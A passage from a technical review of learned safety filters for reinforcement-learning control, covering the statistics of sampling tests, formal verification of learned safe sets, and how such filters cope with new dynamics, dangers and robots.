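### Why filters often work anyway

Learned filters still prevent most violations in experiments. In Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole task, SAC broke a protected limit in 58% of episodes without the filter and in none when trained and tested with it. Nakamura and colleagues' filter raised the share of safe runs on the simulated car from 41% to 100%.

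The bound e/(1 − γ), like CPO's bound on cost, describes a worst case that a policy may never meet, partly because errors far from the limit rarely change a decision. Kushwaha and Biron found that their quadrotors were close enough to a protected limit for the margin to matter in at most 3% of steps. Most of the model's errors therefore had no consequences, and the SAC policies trained with the filter passed the episode test with no margin.

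This protection disappears when a task rewards the policy for staying near the limit. Walker was close to its speed limit in 69% of steps and HalfCheetah in 99%. In the episode tests, 80% of Walker's episodes contained at least one violation with the margins used in training.

Good experimental results are therefore evidence about one policy and one filter in the conditions tested. They can justify using the same combination in the same conditions if the number of episodes is large enough for the risk involved. They do not show that the learned safe set is correct, because the policy may never have visited the states where the set is wrong, and a new policy could visit them right away. The simulation-based filter from Oh and colleagues does not have this weakness, because its safety checks do not rely on a learned value.

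Even the reported reduction in violations may be wrong. An earlier version of the Koopman study reported 96.8% fewer violations on a quadrotor task. Kushwaha and Biron audited it and found that the benchmark started some episodes outside the permitted angles, and that the path the quadrotor had to follow broke the speed limit in 41% of its steps. They withdrew the claim and repeated the experiments. In the corrected version, the filter prevented every violation of the altitude limit it was built to enforce, but the quadrotor broke other limits in 12.6% of steps.

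## Testing and proving a learned safe set

The simplest evidence for a learned safe set is a series of test runs without a violation. If the true violation rate is ε, the chance that N independent runs all stay safe is (1 − ε)^N. An engineer who sees no violation can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − β, that the rate is below any ε for which

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

| Runs, none with a violation | Limit on the rate, 95% confidence | Limit on the rate, 99.9% confidence |
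|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0007% |

At a rate of 0.17%, a million episodes would contain about 1,700 violations. If testing finds no violations, the upper limit on the rate is inversely proportional to the number of episodes, so showing with 99.9% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 6.9 million episodes.

The calculation holds only if the test runs use the same system, policy and distribution of starting states as the runs in deployment. It also fails if the engineer uses the test to choose the policy. Suppose 20 candidate policies all have a true failure rate of 0.17%. Each has a 0.1% chance of passing 4,096 runs, so the chance that at least one passes is about 2%.

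An engineer tests the learned safe set by sampling starting states from it and running the backup policy from each. A starting state may still be recoverable if its run fails, because a better policy might have avoided the failure. A run that stays safe shows only that the state was safe for as long as the run lasted.

Drawing states uniformly also gives little weight to the edge of the set. Suppose the cart's learned set extends 0.001 too far on each side. For speeds up to 1, only about 0.05% of the set is irrecoverable, which satisfies a limit of 0.1%. But a policy rewarded for approaching the wall could enter the irrecoverable part in almost every episode. The cart would pass the wall by at most 0.001, but the limit on the rate applies however small the violations are.

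### Shrinking the set until it passes

If a learned set fails the test, an engineer can remove the doubtful part and test again. Lin and Bansal (2022) give a procedure for this in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*. They apply it to DeepReach, which trains a network on the equations of motion, but the procedure works for any learned safety value V and policy.

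1. Draw N states at random, at first from the whole state space, and simulate the learned safety policy from each.
2. If any run fails, find the failed start with the lowest V, the one that looked safest.
3. Keep only states with a lower V than that, and repeat with N fresh states until no run fails.

If the failed starts had values of 0.3, −0.02 and −0.11, for example, the next round would use only states with V below −0.11. The theorem requires

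N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

which is 75,683 runs per round for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. Such a small β costs little, because N grows only with its logarithm, and it leaves room for repeated testing. Four rounds give a bad set at most four chances of passing by luck. In practice the procedure ended after three or four rounds.

Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained one network for a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The procedure tightened the threshold by 0.37, more than the obstacle's radius of 0.25, and only 3 of a million new starting states from the remaining set then led to failure. The network's errors were concentrated around one heading, but the procedure had tightened the threshold equally for all headings. Sorting states into ten groups by predicted error and correcting each group separately made the set 35% larger. With full training, the car's set did not have to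 shrink. For three cars avoiding one another, a system with nine state variables, the set shrank by 26%.

### Allowing some failures

A single failed start that looked very safe can remove a large part of the set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures among N runs. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the set is at most ε if

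sum from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the chance of k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε, so k = 0 gives the earlier formula. With 4,096 runs and β = 0.001, one failure raises the limit from 0.17% to 0.23%, and ten raise it to 0.59%. FAITH's walking test had about 2 unsafe episodes in 4,096, which gives a limit of 0.27%. Kushwaha and Biron allowed at most 8 unsafe episodes in 300, which satisfies the same inequality for ε = 5% and β = 5%.

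For the three cars, allowing failures increased the verified share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81. The share of the verified set guaranteed to be safe fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, so the upper bound on its unsafe share rose 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%. Whether the larger set is worth the weaker guarantee depends on how harmful a collision would be.

This approach comes from scenario optimization, which imposes a requirement on a random sample of cases instead of on every possible case. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction, the method behind the ensemble margins from Tabbara and colleagues, gives the same guarantee. Users of conformal prediction often state a weaker result, which holds only on average over possible test samples. With 99 runs and no failures, the average safe share is at least 99%, but there is a 10% chance that the share for a particular sample is below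 97.7%.

The guarantee also limits how often outcomes fall outside the set, but not how far outside they fall. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set contains a future outcome with the promised probability, but may still be far from the full set of reachable states. For example, a set that covers 99.9% of a drone's flights could leave out a flight that ends in a crowd.

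If the verified set is too small, the test runs can help improve the network. Lin and Bansal retrain it to predict the outcomes of simulated runs, weighting errors that make a state look too safe 1,000 times as heavily as the opposite errors. They then verify the new set to a limit of 0.01%. The table gives the verified share of the state space.

| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
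|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding one another | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last case, the original network had no verifiable safe set, but its policy could land the rocket safely from almost a fifth of the states.

### Larger systems and short horizons

The number of runs in these formulas does not depend on the number of state variables, so the test also works for large systems. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) use it to compare training methods in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*. They add examples to DeepReach's training by simulating many action sequences from a state and keeping the best. The table shows the percentage of the state space verified to a limit of 0.1%.

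| System | State variables | DeepReach alone | With added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2, plus a fixed motor gain | 0 | 24.6 |
| Racing car on a track | 7 | 0 | 76.1 |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3 | 93.7 |
| Publisher-subscriber benchmark | 40 | 38.2 | 97.1 |

The volume of a learned safe set should be judged against how much of the state space could be safe. The drone's 24.6% is close to the maximum, because its true safe set covers only 26.2% of the state space. The quadrotor's 71.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the pillar itself accounts for only 3.1%. DeepReach alone failed even on the drone, the smallest system, where it converged to a physically impossible solution.

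The racing car's guarantee covers one second of driving. Feng and colleagues also used the car's learned value function in a safety filter for 30 runs of 25 seconds, all starting in the verified set. None of these runs had a collision, whereas the unfiltered controller crashed every time. But the guarantee does not cover the last 24 seconds of each run, and zero collisions in 30 runs is still consistent with a collision rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence.

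These tests don't need the system's equations, but they do need a simulator, because nobody can place a real quadrotor at 75,683 random combinations of position, speed and spin, and every failure would be a crash. The guarantee therefore applies to the simulator. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calculates which states a system with unknown dynamics could reach within a limited number of steps, using conformal prediction to allow for uncertainty. It assumes nothing about the dynamics, but conformal prediction still requires the calibration data to resemble the data met in use. Methods that recalibrate at run time try to relax this requirement.

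### Why a proof needs more than samples

Suppose a million recorded transitions show the cart braking properly. A patch of oil between the sampled positions would leave all the records unchanged, but a cart that braked there could hit the wall. A proof for every state has to rule out the patch, which requires knowledge beyond the records, usually from a model.

Most such proofs use a safety certificate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a function that replaces a condition on whole trajectories with one that an engineer can check state by state. The barrier condition is an example.

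#### Searching for a counterexample

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, prove that a safety critic is a valid filter if it meets two conditions wherever Q(s, a) ≤ 0:

- h(s) ≤ 0, so the state is not itself unsafe;
- some next action a′ has Q(s′, a′) ≤ 0, so the system can continue safely.

After ordinary training with the discounted safety update, a solver looks for a state and action that break either condition. Each hidden unit in the critic either passes on its input or outputs 0, so the solver can treat it as a yes/no choice. The critic's 128 hidden units allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, but the solver can exclude many by calculating the range of each unit's input. If it finds a counterexample, training corrects the critic there and the search starts again. If it proves that none exists, the conditions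 hold everywhere in the region searched.

To check the condition on the next action, the solver tests only the action chosen by a trained backup policy instead of trying every a′. If that action has Q ≤ 0, a suitable action exists. Otherwise, the solver reports a problem, even though another action might have worked. This shortcut can therefore reject a valid critic but never accept an invalid one.

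Correcting counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set. With a standard network, the verified set ended up empty on all four test systems. Li and colleagues avoid this by using two networks, one that receives only the state and one that receives both the state and the action, and multiplying their outputs. They do this because an action's effect on safety depends on the state. Their verified sets were 10% to 33% smaller than the sets before final verification. On the double integrator, one of the four systems, the critic had initially classified part of the forbidden zone as safe. The verified set excluded that zone but was smaller than the true safe set.

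Proving the filter safe requires a model, even though running it does not. To evaluate Q(s′, a′), the solver needs a formula for the next state s′ that holds for every state and action. Each test system had only three to six variables, counting both state and action variables.

#### A filter with a readable structure

Proofs are easier when the filter is simpler than a general network. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, build theirs as a quadratic program, a small optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It plans a short sequence of actions y and executes the first. The objective keeps that action close to the task policy's proposal, and the constraints are

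Hy + Ws + w ≥ 0.

A conventional filter of this kind calculates H, W and w from the equations of motion, but here PPO learns them from rewards that penalize violations and large corrections.

The certificate covers linear systems, whose next state is As + Ba for fixed matrices A and B. It involves a search, over every state in a candidate safe set and every proposed action, for the executed action that takes the system furthest outside the set. If the system stays inside the set even in this worst case, the filter is safe forever. This search is hard to solve exactly, so Yin and colleagues suggest a simplified version that never passes an unsafe filter, though it can fail a safe one. The candidate set must also have flat sides, so on the cart it could only approximate the curved boundary p + v²/2 = 1 from inside.

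In 100 simulated episodes of balancing a pole under the strongest disturbance, the structured filter had no violations. An ordinary network trained as a filter broke the limits in 9.56% of steps, and the unfiltered controller broke them in 85.31%. These test results do not prove that the structured filter is safe. The paper gives no certificate value for any trained filter, and the theorem does not apply to the simulated pole because the pole is nonlinear. The theorem also assumes that the quadratic program is solved exactly, while the method normally stops after a fixed number of solver steps, such as 10.

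#### Filling the gaps between samples

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* rules out the patch of oil without equations. It uses the Lipschitz limit L mentioned earlier, which here covers changes in the action as well as the state. The method divides a two-dimensional state space into triangles with a sampled state at each corner, and makes the barrier b a flat surface over each triangle.

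Inside a triangle whose longest side is c, the next state differs by at most Lc from the value interpolated between the corners. If the slope of b is at most m, the resulting error in b is at most mLc. The method therefore requires a margin of that size at every corner:

b(s′) > g·b(s) + mLc,

where g ≥ 0 is a number that it chooses for each triangle. (If neighbouring corners use different actions, c must include the difference between those too.) The inequality then guarantees safety at every point of the triangle, including the points nobody sampled.

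This margin can be large. One test system had L = 4.05 and samples 0.02 apart, which made the longest side of each triangle 0.028. A corner on the edge of the safe set therefore had to lead to a state at least 0.115 inside it, in a square only 2 units wide. Because of this margin, the method can prove only sets whose edge states move inwards. It cannot prove the cart's full safe set, because a cart with V = 0 stays at V = 0 even under full braking.

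That test used 10,201 sampled states and, like all the tests, had two state variables. The same spacing would take about a million samples for three variables and a trillion for six. On a linear system with a controllable input, 441 states with 21 actions each were enough to obtain a safe set almost as large as the true one.

L takes the place of a model. Engineers can estimate it from data, but the system's steepest change may be steeper than any in the data. The patch of oil would not change such an estimate. In the linear tests, L came from the system's matrices.

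### Simulating the escape instead of certifying it

An engineer who has the equations can also use them directly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, which certifies only a small base set around a resting point. A simple linear controller provably keeps the system inside this set, and a learned backup policy has to bring the system there from elsewhere. In training, the policy receives a value of γⁿ for arriving safely after n steps and 0 for failing, so it learns to arrive quickly.

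At every step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the simulated path stays safe and reaches the base set within a fixed time, the current state belongs to the certified set. The filter then calculates how the next action would shift this path. It executes the action closest to the proposed one, chosen from those that still let the backup policy reach the base set safely within the fixed time.

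The backup policy needs no certificate because the simulation checks its behaviour each time. A poor backup policy makes the certified set smaller but not unsafe. On a simulated vehicle with three state variables, the learned backup policy gave a set more than 40% larger than a hand-designed one. With a longer simulation time, the learned policy's set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set in the cross-section tested.

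Yun and colleagues also had a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables follow a loop that deliberately rose above a forbidden ceiling. All 10,000 test episodes, 1,000 for each of ten trained policies, were safe. The quadrotor's average distance from the intended path was 0.59 metres, versus 1.34 metres with a hand-designed backup policy. No episode was safe when they removed the filter after training. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger.

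All of this depends on the simulated path being correct. Starting from p = 0.66 and v = 0.8, the simulated cart stops at 0.98 under full braking. If the real brakes are 10% weaker, the real cart stops at 1.016, past the wall. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and have no randomness, and that decisions are frequent enough. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware.

| Method | Knowledge of the system in the proof | Largest system tested | What makes the proven set smaller |
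|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Q-filter | equations for the next state | 6 state and action variables | corrections after counterexamples |
| Quadratic-program filter | matrices A and B of a linear system | 4 state variables, no certificate value reported | flat-sided sets and a simplified search |
| Piecewise-linear barrier | the limit L | 2 state variables | the margin between samples |
| PS2-RL | equations or a differentiable simulator, also at run time | 10 state variables | the backup policy's skill and the time allowed |

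Yun and colleagues consider formal guarantees generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Wang and colleagues recommend reachability values learned by reinforcement learning when engineers can run a system but don't have its equations. Without those equations, only the piecewise-linear barrier proof, of the four, could apply, and only to a system with very few variables and a trustworthy L. For larger systems, the strongest available evidence is a sampling test of the final policy, together with the test's starting distribution, time horizon and number of failures.

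## Whether a learned safe set holds in new conditions

Even when a sampling test gives a statistical guarantee, the guarantee covers only the conditions of the test. After deployment, the system can reach states that were rare or absent in training, an engineer can replace the task policy, the machine can start to respond differently to the same actions, or something that was harmless can become dangerous.

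The first two changes leave the true safe set unchanged. If a cart trained at speeds up to 1 reaches a speed of 1.5, its stopping distance is still v²/2. The critic may be wrong at that speed, but more data would correct it. New dynamics and new dangers change the true safe set, so even a critic that was perfect at the end of training becomes wrong.

Suppose the cart's brakes wear down to half their strength. Full braking is now a = −0.5, and the stopping distance doubles from v²/2 to v².

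| | Original brakes | Half-strength brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance at v = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Stopping point from p = 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| True safety value V | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| Learned safety value | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Irrecoverable share of states, speeds up to 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

The state p = 0.5, v = 0.8 is now irrecoverable, but the learned value still classifies it as safe. A filter with no margin would let the cart roll to p = 0.68 before braking, and the cart would hit the wall at a speed of about 0.57. Worn brakes do not affect coasting or accelerating, so the fault could not be detected from the cart's motion before it braked. According to *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), safety values are hard to adapt to changes of this kind, whether they are computed from equations or learned.

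### Filters that learn from camera images

Much of the evidence on new conditions comes from latent safety filters, like the latent barrier described earlier. These filters are not model-free, because their critic and backup policy learn inside a world model, which is a learned model of the dynamics. An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state, and a second network predicts how an action will change that state. Training inside the world model causes no new accidents, but the model's errors can pass into the safety value. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that these errors can grow when conditions change.

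One early latent safety filter guarded a robot arm that picked up an open bag of sweets. The robot had trained on one kind of bag. In tests with other colours, contents and backgrounds, the filter detected a coming spill but did not prevent it. Detection requires only the right sign of V, while prevention also requires a backup policy that works on the new bag.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

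A world model can predict a safe outcome for an unsafe action when the situation is missing from its training data. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car drove into a forbidden region that the training data didn't cover, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A critic trained on this prediction would rate the manoeuvre as safe. Their pessimistic filter, UNISafe, addresses this problem by treating disagreement above the threshold ε as a failure.

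They set ε using recordings held back from training, 500 of them for the car. For each recording, they find the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stay below, and they choose ε so that about 95% of these levels fall under it. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not guarantee that disagreement will exceed ε in unfamiliar ones. Raising ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that the critic classified as safe from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 cut that share to 3%, but also reduced the share of safe states classified as safe from 93% to 85%.

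Seo and colleagues also varied how much unsafe driving the training data contained. Every dataset had 1,000 recordings of a car that always avoided a round obstacle, plus some recordings of random driving in which the car sometimes hit it. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which a critic that classifies every state as safe scores 50%.

| Random recordings | Share of data in the obstacle | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
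|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

Pessimism helped most when the data contained few failures and made no difference with 500 or more random recordings. The plain filter's drop between 50 and 100 recordings suggests that its results also varied between training runs.

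A new task policy was a harder test for the plain filter. In the simulated task of pulling a block from a stack, the training data came from a single task policy. Seo and colleagues also tried a second policy, which imitates recorded demonstrations, and a harder version of the task with varied block sizes, weights and friction. Each cell shows the percentage of failed episodes, then the percentage of unfinished ones.

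| Task policy and blocks | No filter | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second policy, usual blocks | 44 / 4 | 51 / 7 | 15 / 28 |
| First policy, varied blocks | 52 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 22 / 14 |
| Second policy, varied blocks | 58 / 25 | 62 / 20 | 31 / 31 |

With the second policy, the plain filter was worse than no filter. On the varied blocks, it sometimes detected the danger too late and then made an abrupt movement that toppled the stack. UNISafe cut failures sharply, but many of the episodes it saved from failure ended without completing the task. Successful episodes rose only from 52% to 57% with the second policy and the usual blocks.

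On the physical Jenga robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe. However, a person or a learned policy might react to the filter's corrections by continuing to push, which a replayed sequence cannot do.

### Naming a new danger at run time

Disagreement between networks cannot reveal that a familiar place has become forbidden. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify what is now unsafe with an image. For example, if a robot arm that sweeps sweets across a table must now keep them out of the left corner, the user provides an image of sweets in that corner.

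The danger signal is the similarity between the current latent state and the latent state of the forbidden image. Similarity between raw latent states is a poor measure of danger, so another network learns to extract the relevant features, such as the objects' positions. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as the forbidden image. The critic therefore learns a value V(s; c) for any state s and any forbidden image c, and it needs no retraining when c changes.

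On a simulated car, Agrawal and colleagues compared this filter on 50 different images with an ordinary latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle. The backup policy kept the car safe in 92.4% of tests that began in a safe state, compared with 90.8% for the fixed filter. However, the critic classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4.1%. Without the extra network, that figure was 48%.

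The user can also set how similar a state must be to a forbidden one before it counts as forbidden. With the forbidden radius set to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the same trained filter kept the car at average minimum distances of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. Agrawal and colleagues choose the similarity threshold with conformal prediction, which guarantees that the threshold identifies a stated share of forbidden states. They then apply the same threshold to the learned safety value, assuming that the value's errors are small, so the guarantee does not cover the filter's decisions.

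On the physical arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps that pushed objects close to a forbidden region. The AnySafe filter kept violations of the required distance below 2%. They also trained three fixed filters, each for a different region. All three missed a new forbidden region between two of the old ones, but AnySafe recognised it.

AnySafe adapts only to images like those its world model was trained on. It also needs labelled object positions to learn similarity, and someone must know about the new danger and have a picture of it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) replaces the picture with a written instruction. In one of its block-stacking tests, the filter worked best in new scenes when only the colours had changed.

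### Moving a filter to another robot

A new robot changes both the dynamics and the body. If two arms with different link lengths move their hands along the same path, one elbow may hit an obstacle that the other misses. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one safety critic for several robots by describing each robot as a list of links. The critic receives each link's position, orientation and speed, and the distance and direction from the link to nearby objects. It scores every link and bases its decision mainly on the worst score. Because the list can have any length, the same critic can evaluate arms with six or seven joints.

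They tested it in simulation on five two-armed robots and five tasks, with an obstacle in the robot's path. They trained each filter on four robots, then tested it on those four and on the fifth. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and three others | Filter trained only on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
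| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |

On average, a filter that had never controlled the robot prevented a little over a fifth of the collisions. The Franka-Panda is the clearest test of transfer, since it has seven joints per arm and the other four robots have six. The last column is based on only 250 episodes per robot, so the small improvement on the Franka-Panda and the small deterioration on the Piper could both be due to chance. The new robot was new to the filter, but Tabbara and colleagues note that the pretrained network that processes the images and the robot's pose may already have seen all five robots.

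Filters trained on one robot had collisions in 54.4% of episodes on unfamiliar robots, compared with 49.8% for filters trained on four. Even on familiar robots, the rate was 39.8%. The discount factor of 0.9 may partly explain these high rates. In the earlier example of an unavoidable violation, that discount made a state four steps before the violation look safe, and four steps is only 0.16 seconds at this filter's 25 decisions per second.

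### Widening the margin after errors

The filters described so far keep their margins fixed after training. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the margin while the system runs. After each step, their method compares the critic's prediction with the value the critic gives the state the system reached.

This comparison can detect the cart's worn brakes when the cart is braking. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the learned value is −0.18 and should stay at −0.18 under full braking. After 0.05 time units with half-strength brakes, the cart is at p = 0.539 with v = 0.775, where the learned value is −0.160, so the critic underestimated the danger by 0.020. If the cart coasts instead, the prediction is correct and the comparison does not detect the wear.

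The filter keeps a list of these underestimates and adds a margin to its next prediction. The margin is large enough to cover a share 1 − α_t of the past underestimates, and α_t changes after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − e_t).

Here e_t is 1 if the latest underestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the error rate the user will accept, and λ sets how fast α_t changes. The tests on a simulated car used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so an error lowers α_t by 0.04 and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. After an error at α_t = 0.2, the margin must cover 84% of past underestimates instead of 80%. If α_t falls to 0, the margin becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over.

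In the long run, the share of steps with an error approaches α, whatever happens to the dynamics. After T steps, it differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(λT).

If α_t starts at 0.2, this is 17/T, so the guarantee permits up to 0.2T + 17 errors. That allows up to 37 errors in the first 100 steps or 217 in the first 1,000, and the errors need not be evenly spread.

A long period without errors also makes the filter slower to react. Over 80 steps without an error, α_t rises from 0.2 to 1 and the margin shrinks to zero. If the brakes then fail, it can take about 25 errors in a row to force the backup policy to take over. With half-strength brakes, the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8 passes the limit after about 17 steps, even if it brakes fully from the start.

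Huriot and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with random variation in its speed and steering, both of which had been exact in training. The table shows the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, in which the learned safety value fell below the required level.

| Disturbance | No filter | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
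| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

On a harder Safety-Gymnasium task, the adaptive margin with α = 0.1 reduced such steps from 140 to 20 per 1,000. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with the adaptive margin, 1.16 with the fixed margin, and 5.92 without a filter.

These counts, like the guarantee, define violations by the learned value, not by real collisions. If the critic is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, its prediction and the later value share the same error, so the method records almost no error.

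An engineer who has candidate equations can respond faster. *LBA-CBF* (2026) keeps several dynamics models, checks which best predicted the last few steps, and can enforce the barrier condition for every model that remains plausible. On the cart, one braking step would distinguish the two brake strengths, because the speed would fall to 0.775 instead of 0.75. The method is model-based and helps only if one of its models resembles the new dynamics.

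### From a simulator to a machine

Moving a filter from a simulator to a physical robot changes the dynamics, but engineers can prepare for this. For example, they can train against an adversary that may alter the simulated system within set limits. If the adversary can weaken the cart's brakes by up to half, the cart learns the safe set for stopping distance v², which holds for any brakes at least half as strong as the originals. This set excludes another twelfth of the states with speeds up to 1, even if the brakes never wear, and it fails if they fall to 40% strength.

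*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to walking robots. Training repeatedly pits the robot's controller against a simulated adversary, updates a safety critic and keeps a ranking of the strongest policies. While the robot walks, the filter simulates what the adversary could do next and blocks any action after which the robot would lose. The learned critic therefore need not be exact, but the filter needs a simulator at run time, and the safety of each decision depends on how closely that simulator matches the robot.

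Another adversarial method, *MAGICS* (2024), produced a safety policy for a physical four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. People pulled on the robot with forces that peaked above 120 newtons, and it withstood them for the full 25 seconds of the test. This is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work on hardware, but one run without a fall is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95%.

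The requirement used in training also has to fit the manoeuvre. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), the same type of robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, in simulation and on hardware. A filter trained only to get the robot to the far side often got it across but left it liable to fall on landing. A filter trained to also keep it safe afterwards had a significantly higher success rate.

#### A bound for new environments

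*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a "lab" stage between simulation and the real world. It first trains a task policy and a backup policy in simulation, using the safety Bellman equation for the backup policy. In the lab stage, a filter blocks unsafe actions while the robot explores more realistic conditions. For the final step, the paper uses PAC-Bayes theory to bound how well the policies will perform in unseen environments.

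The theory applies to a probability distribution over policies. The engineer fixes one distribution before training and ends with another. A standard bound then states that, with confidence 1 − δ,

failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training environments + √[(K + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)].

N is the number of training environments, and K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far training has moved the policies. Suppose the policies fail in 5% of training environments, K = 5 and δ = 0.01. The bound on the failure rate is then 30% with 100 environments, 13% with 1,000 and 7.7% with 10,000. Longer runs in the same environments do not improve the bound, because they do not increase N.

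The bound requires the new environments to come from the same distribution as the training ones. It can cover a new arrangement of furniture, but not a worn motor or a kind of building that was absent from training.

### Tolerated, detected and unnoticed changes

A learned filter tolerates changes that training allowed for, such as pushes within the adversary's limits, and some changes unrelated to the danger. When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the Jenga robot's target block, the disagreement between networks stayed below ε and the filter kept working.

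It can detect larger changes if it monitors its own predictions. With images that differed greatly from the training data, the disagreement exceeded ε even for the backup policy's action. Seo and colleagues make the robot halt and ask a person for help when this happens. Halting is sensible for an arm above a table, but a cart travelling at 0.8 cannot halt at once, so it would have to detect the change while it still had room to stop.

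The filter cannot detect other changes because its input does not contain them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder can give a safe and an unsafe state the same latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. If an encoder dropped the difference between an open bag and a sealed one, the filter would either let the open bag spill or restrict the sealed one unnecessarily. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one with a separate encoder trained for safety confused such states least, blocked the fewest safe actions, and reached the most goals.

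A new danger can also go undetected. Suppose someone leaves a box on the cart's track at p = 0.6. The cart's critic receives only position and velocity, which are the same with or without the box, so its safety values do not change. The values from several critics would be as close together as before, and every prediction would remain accurate until the cart hit the box.
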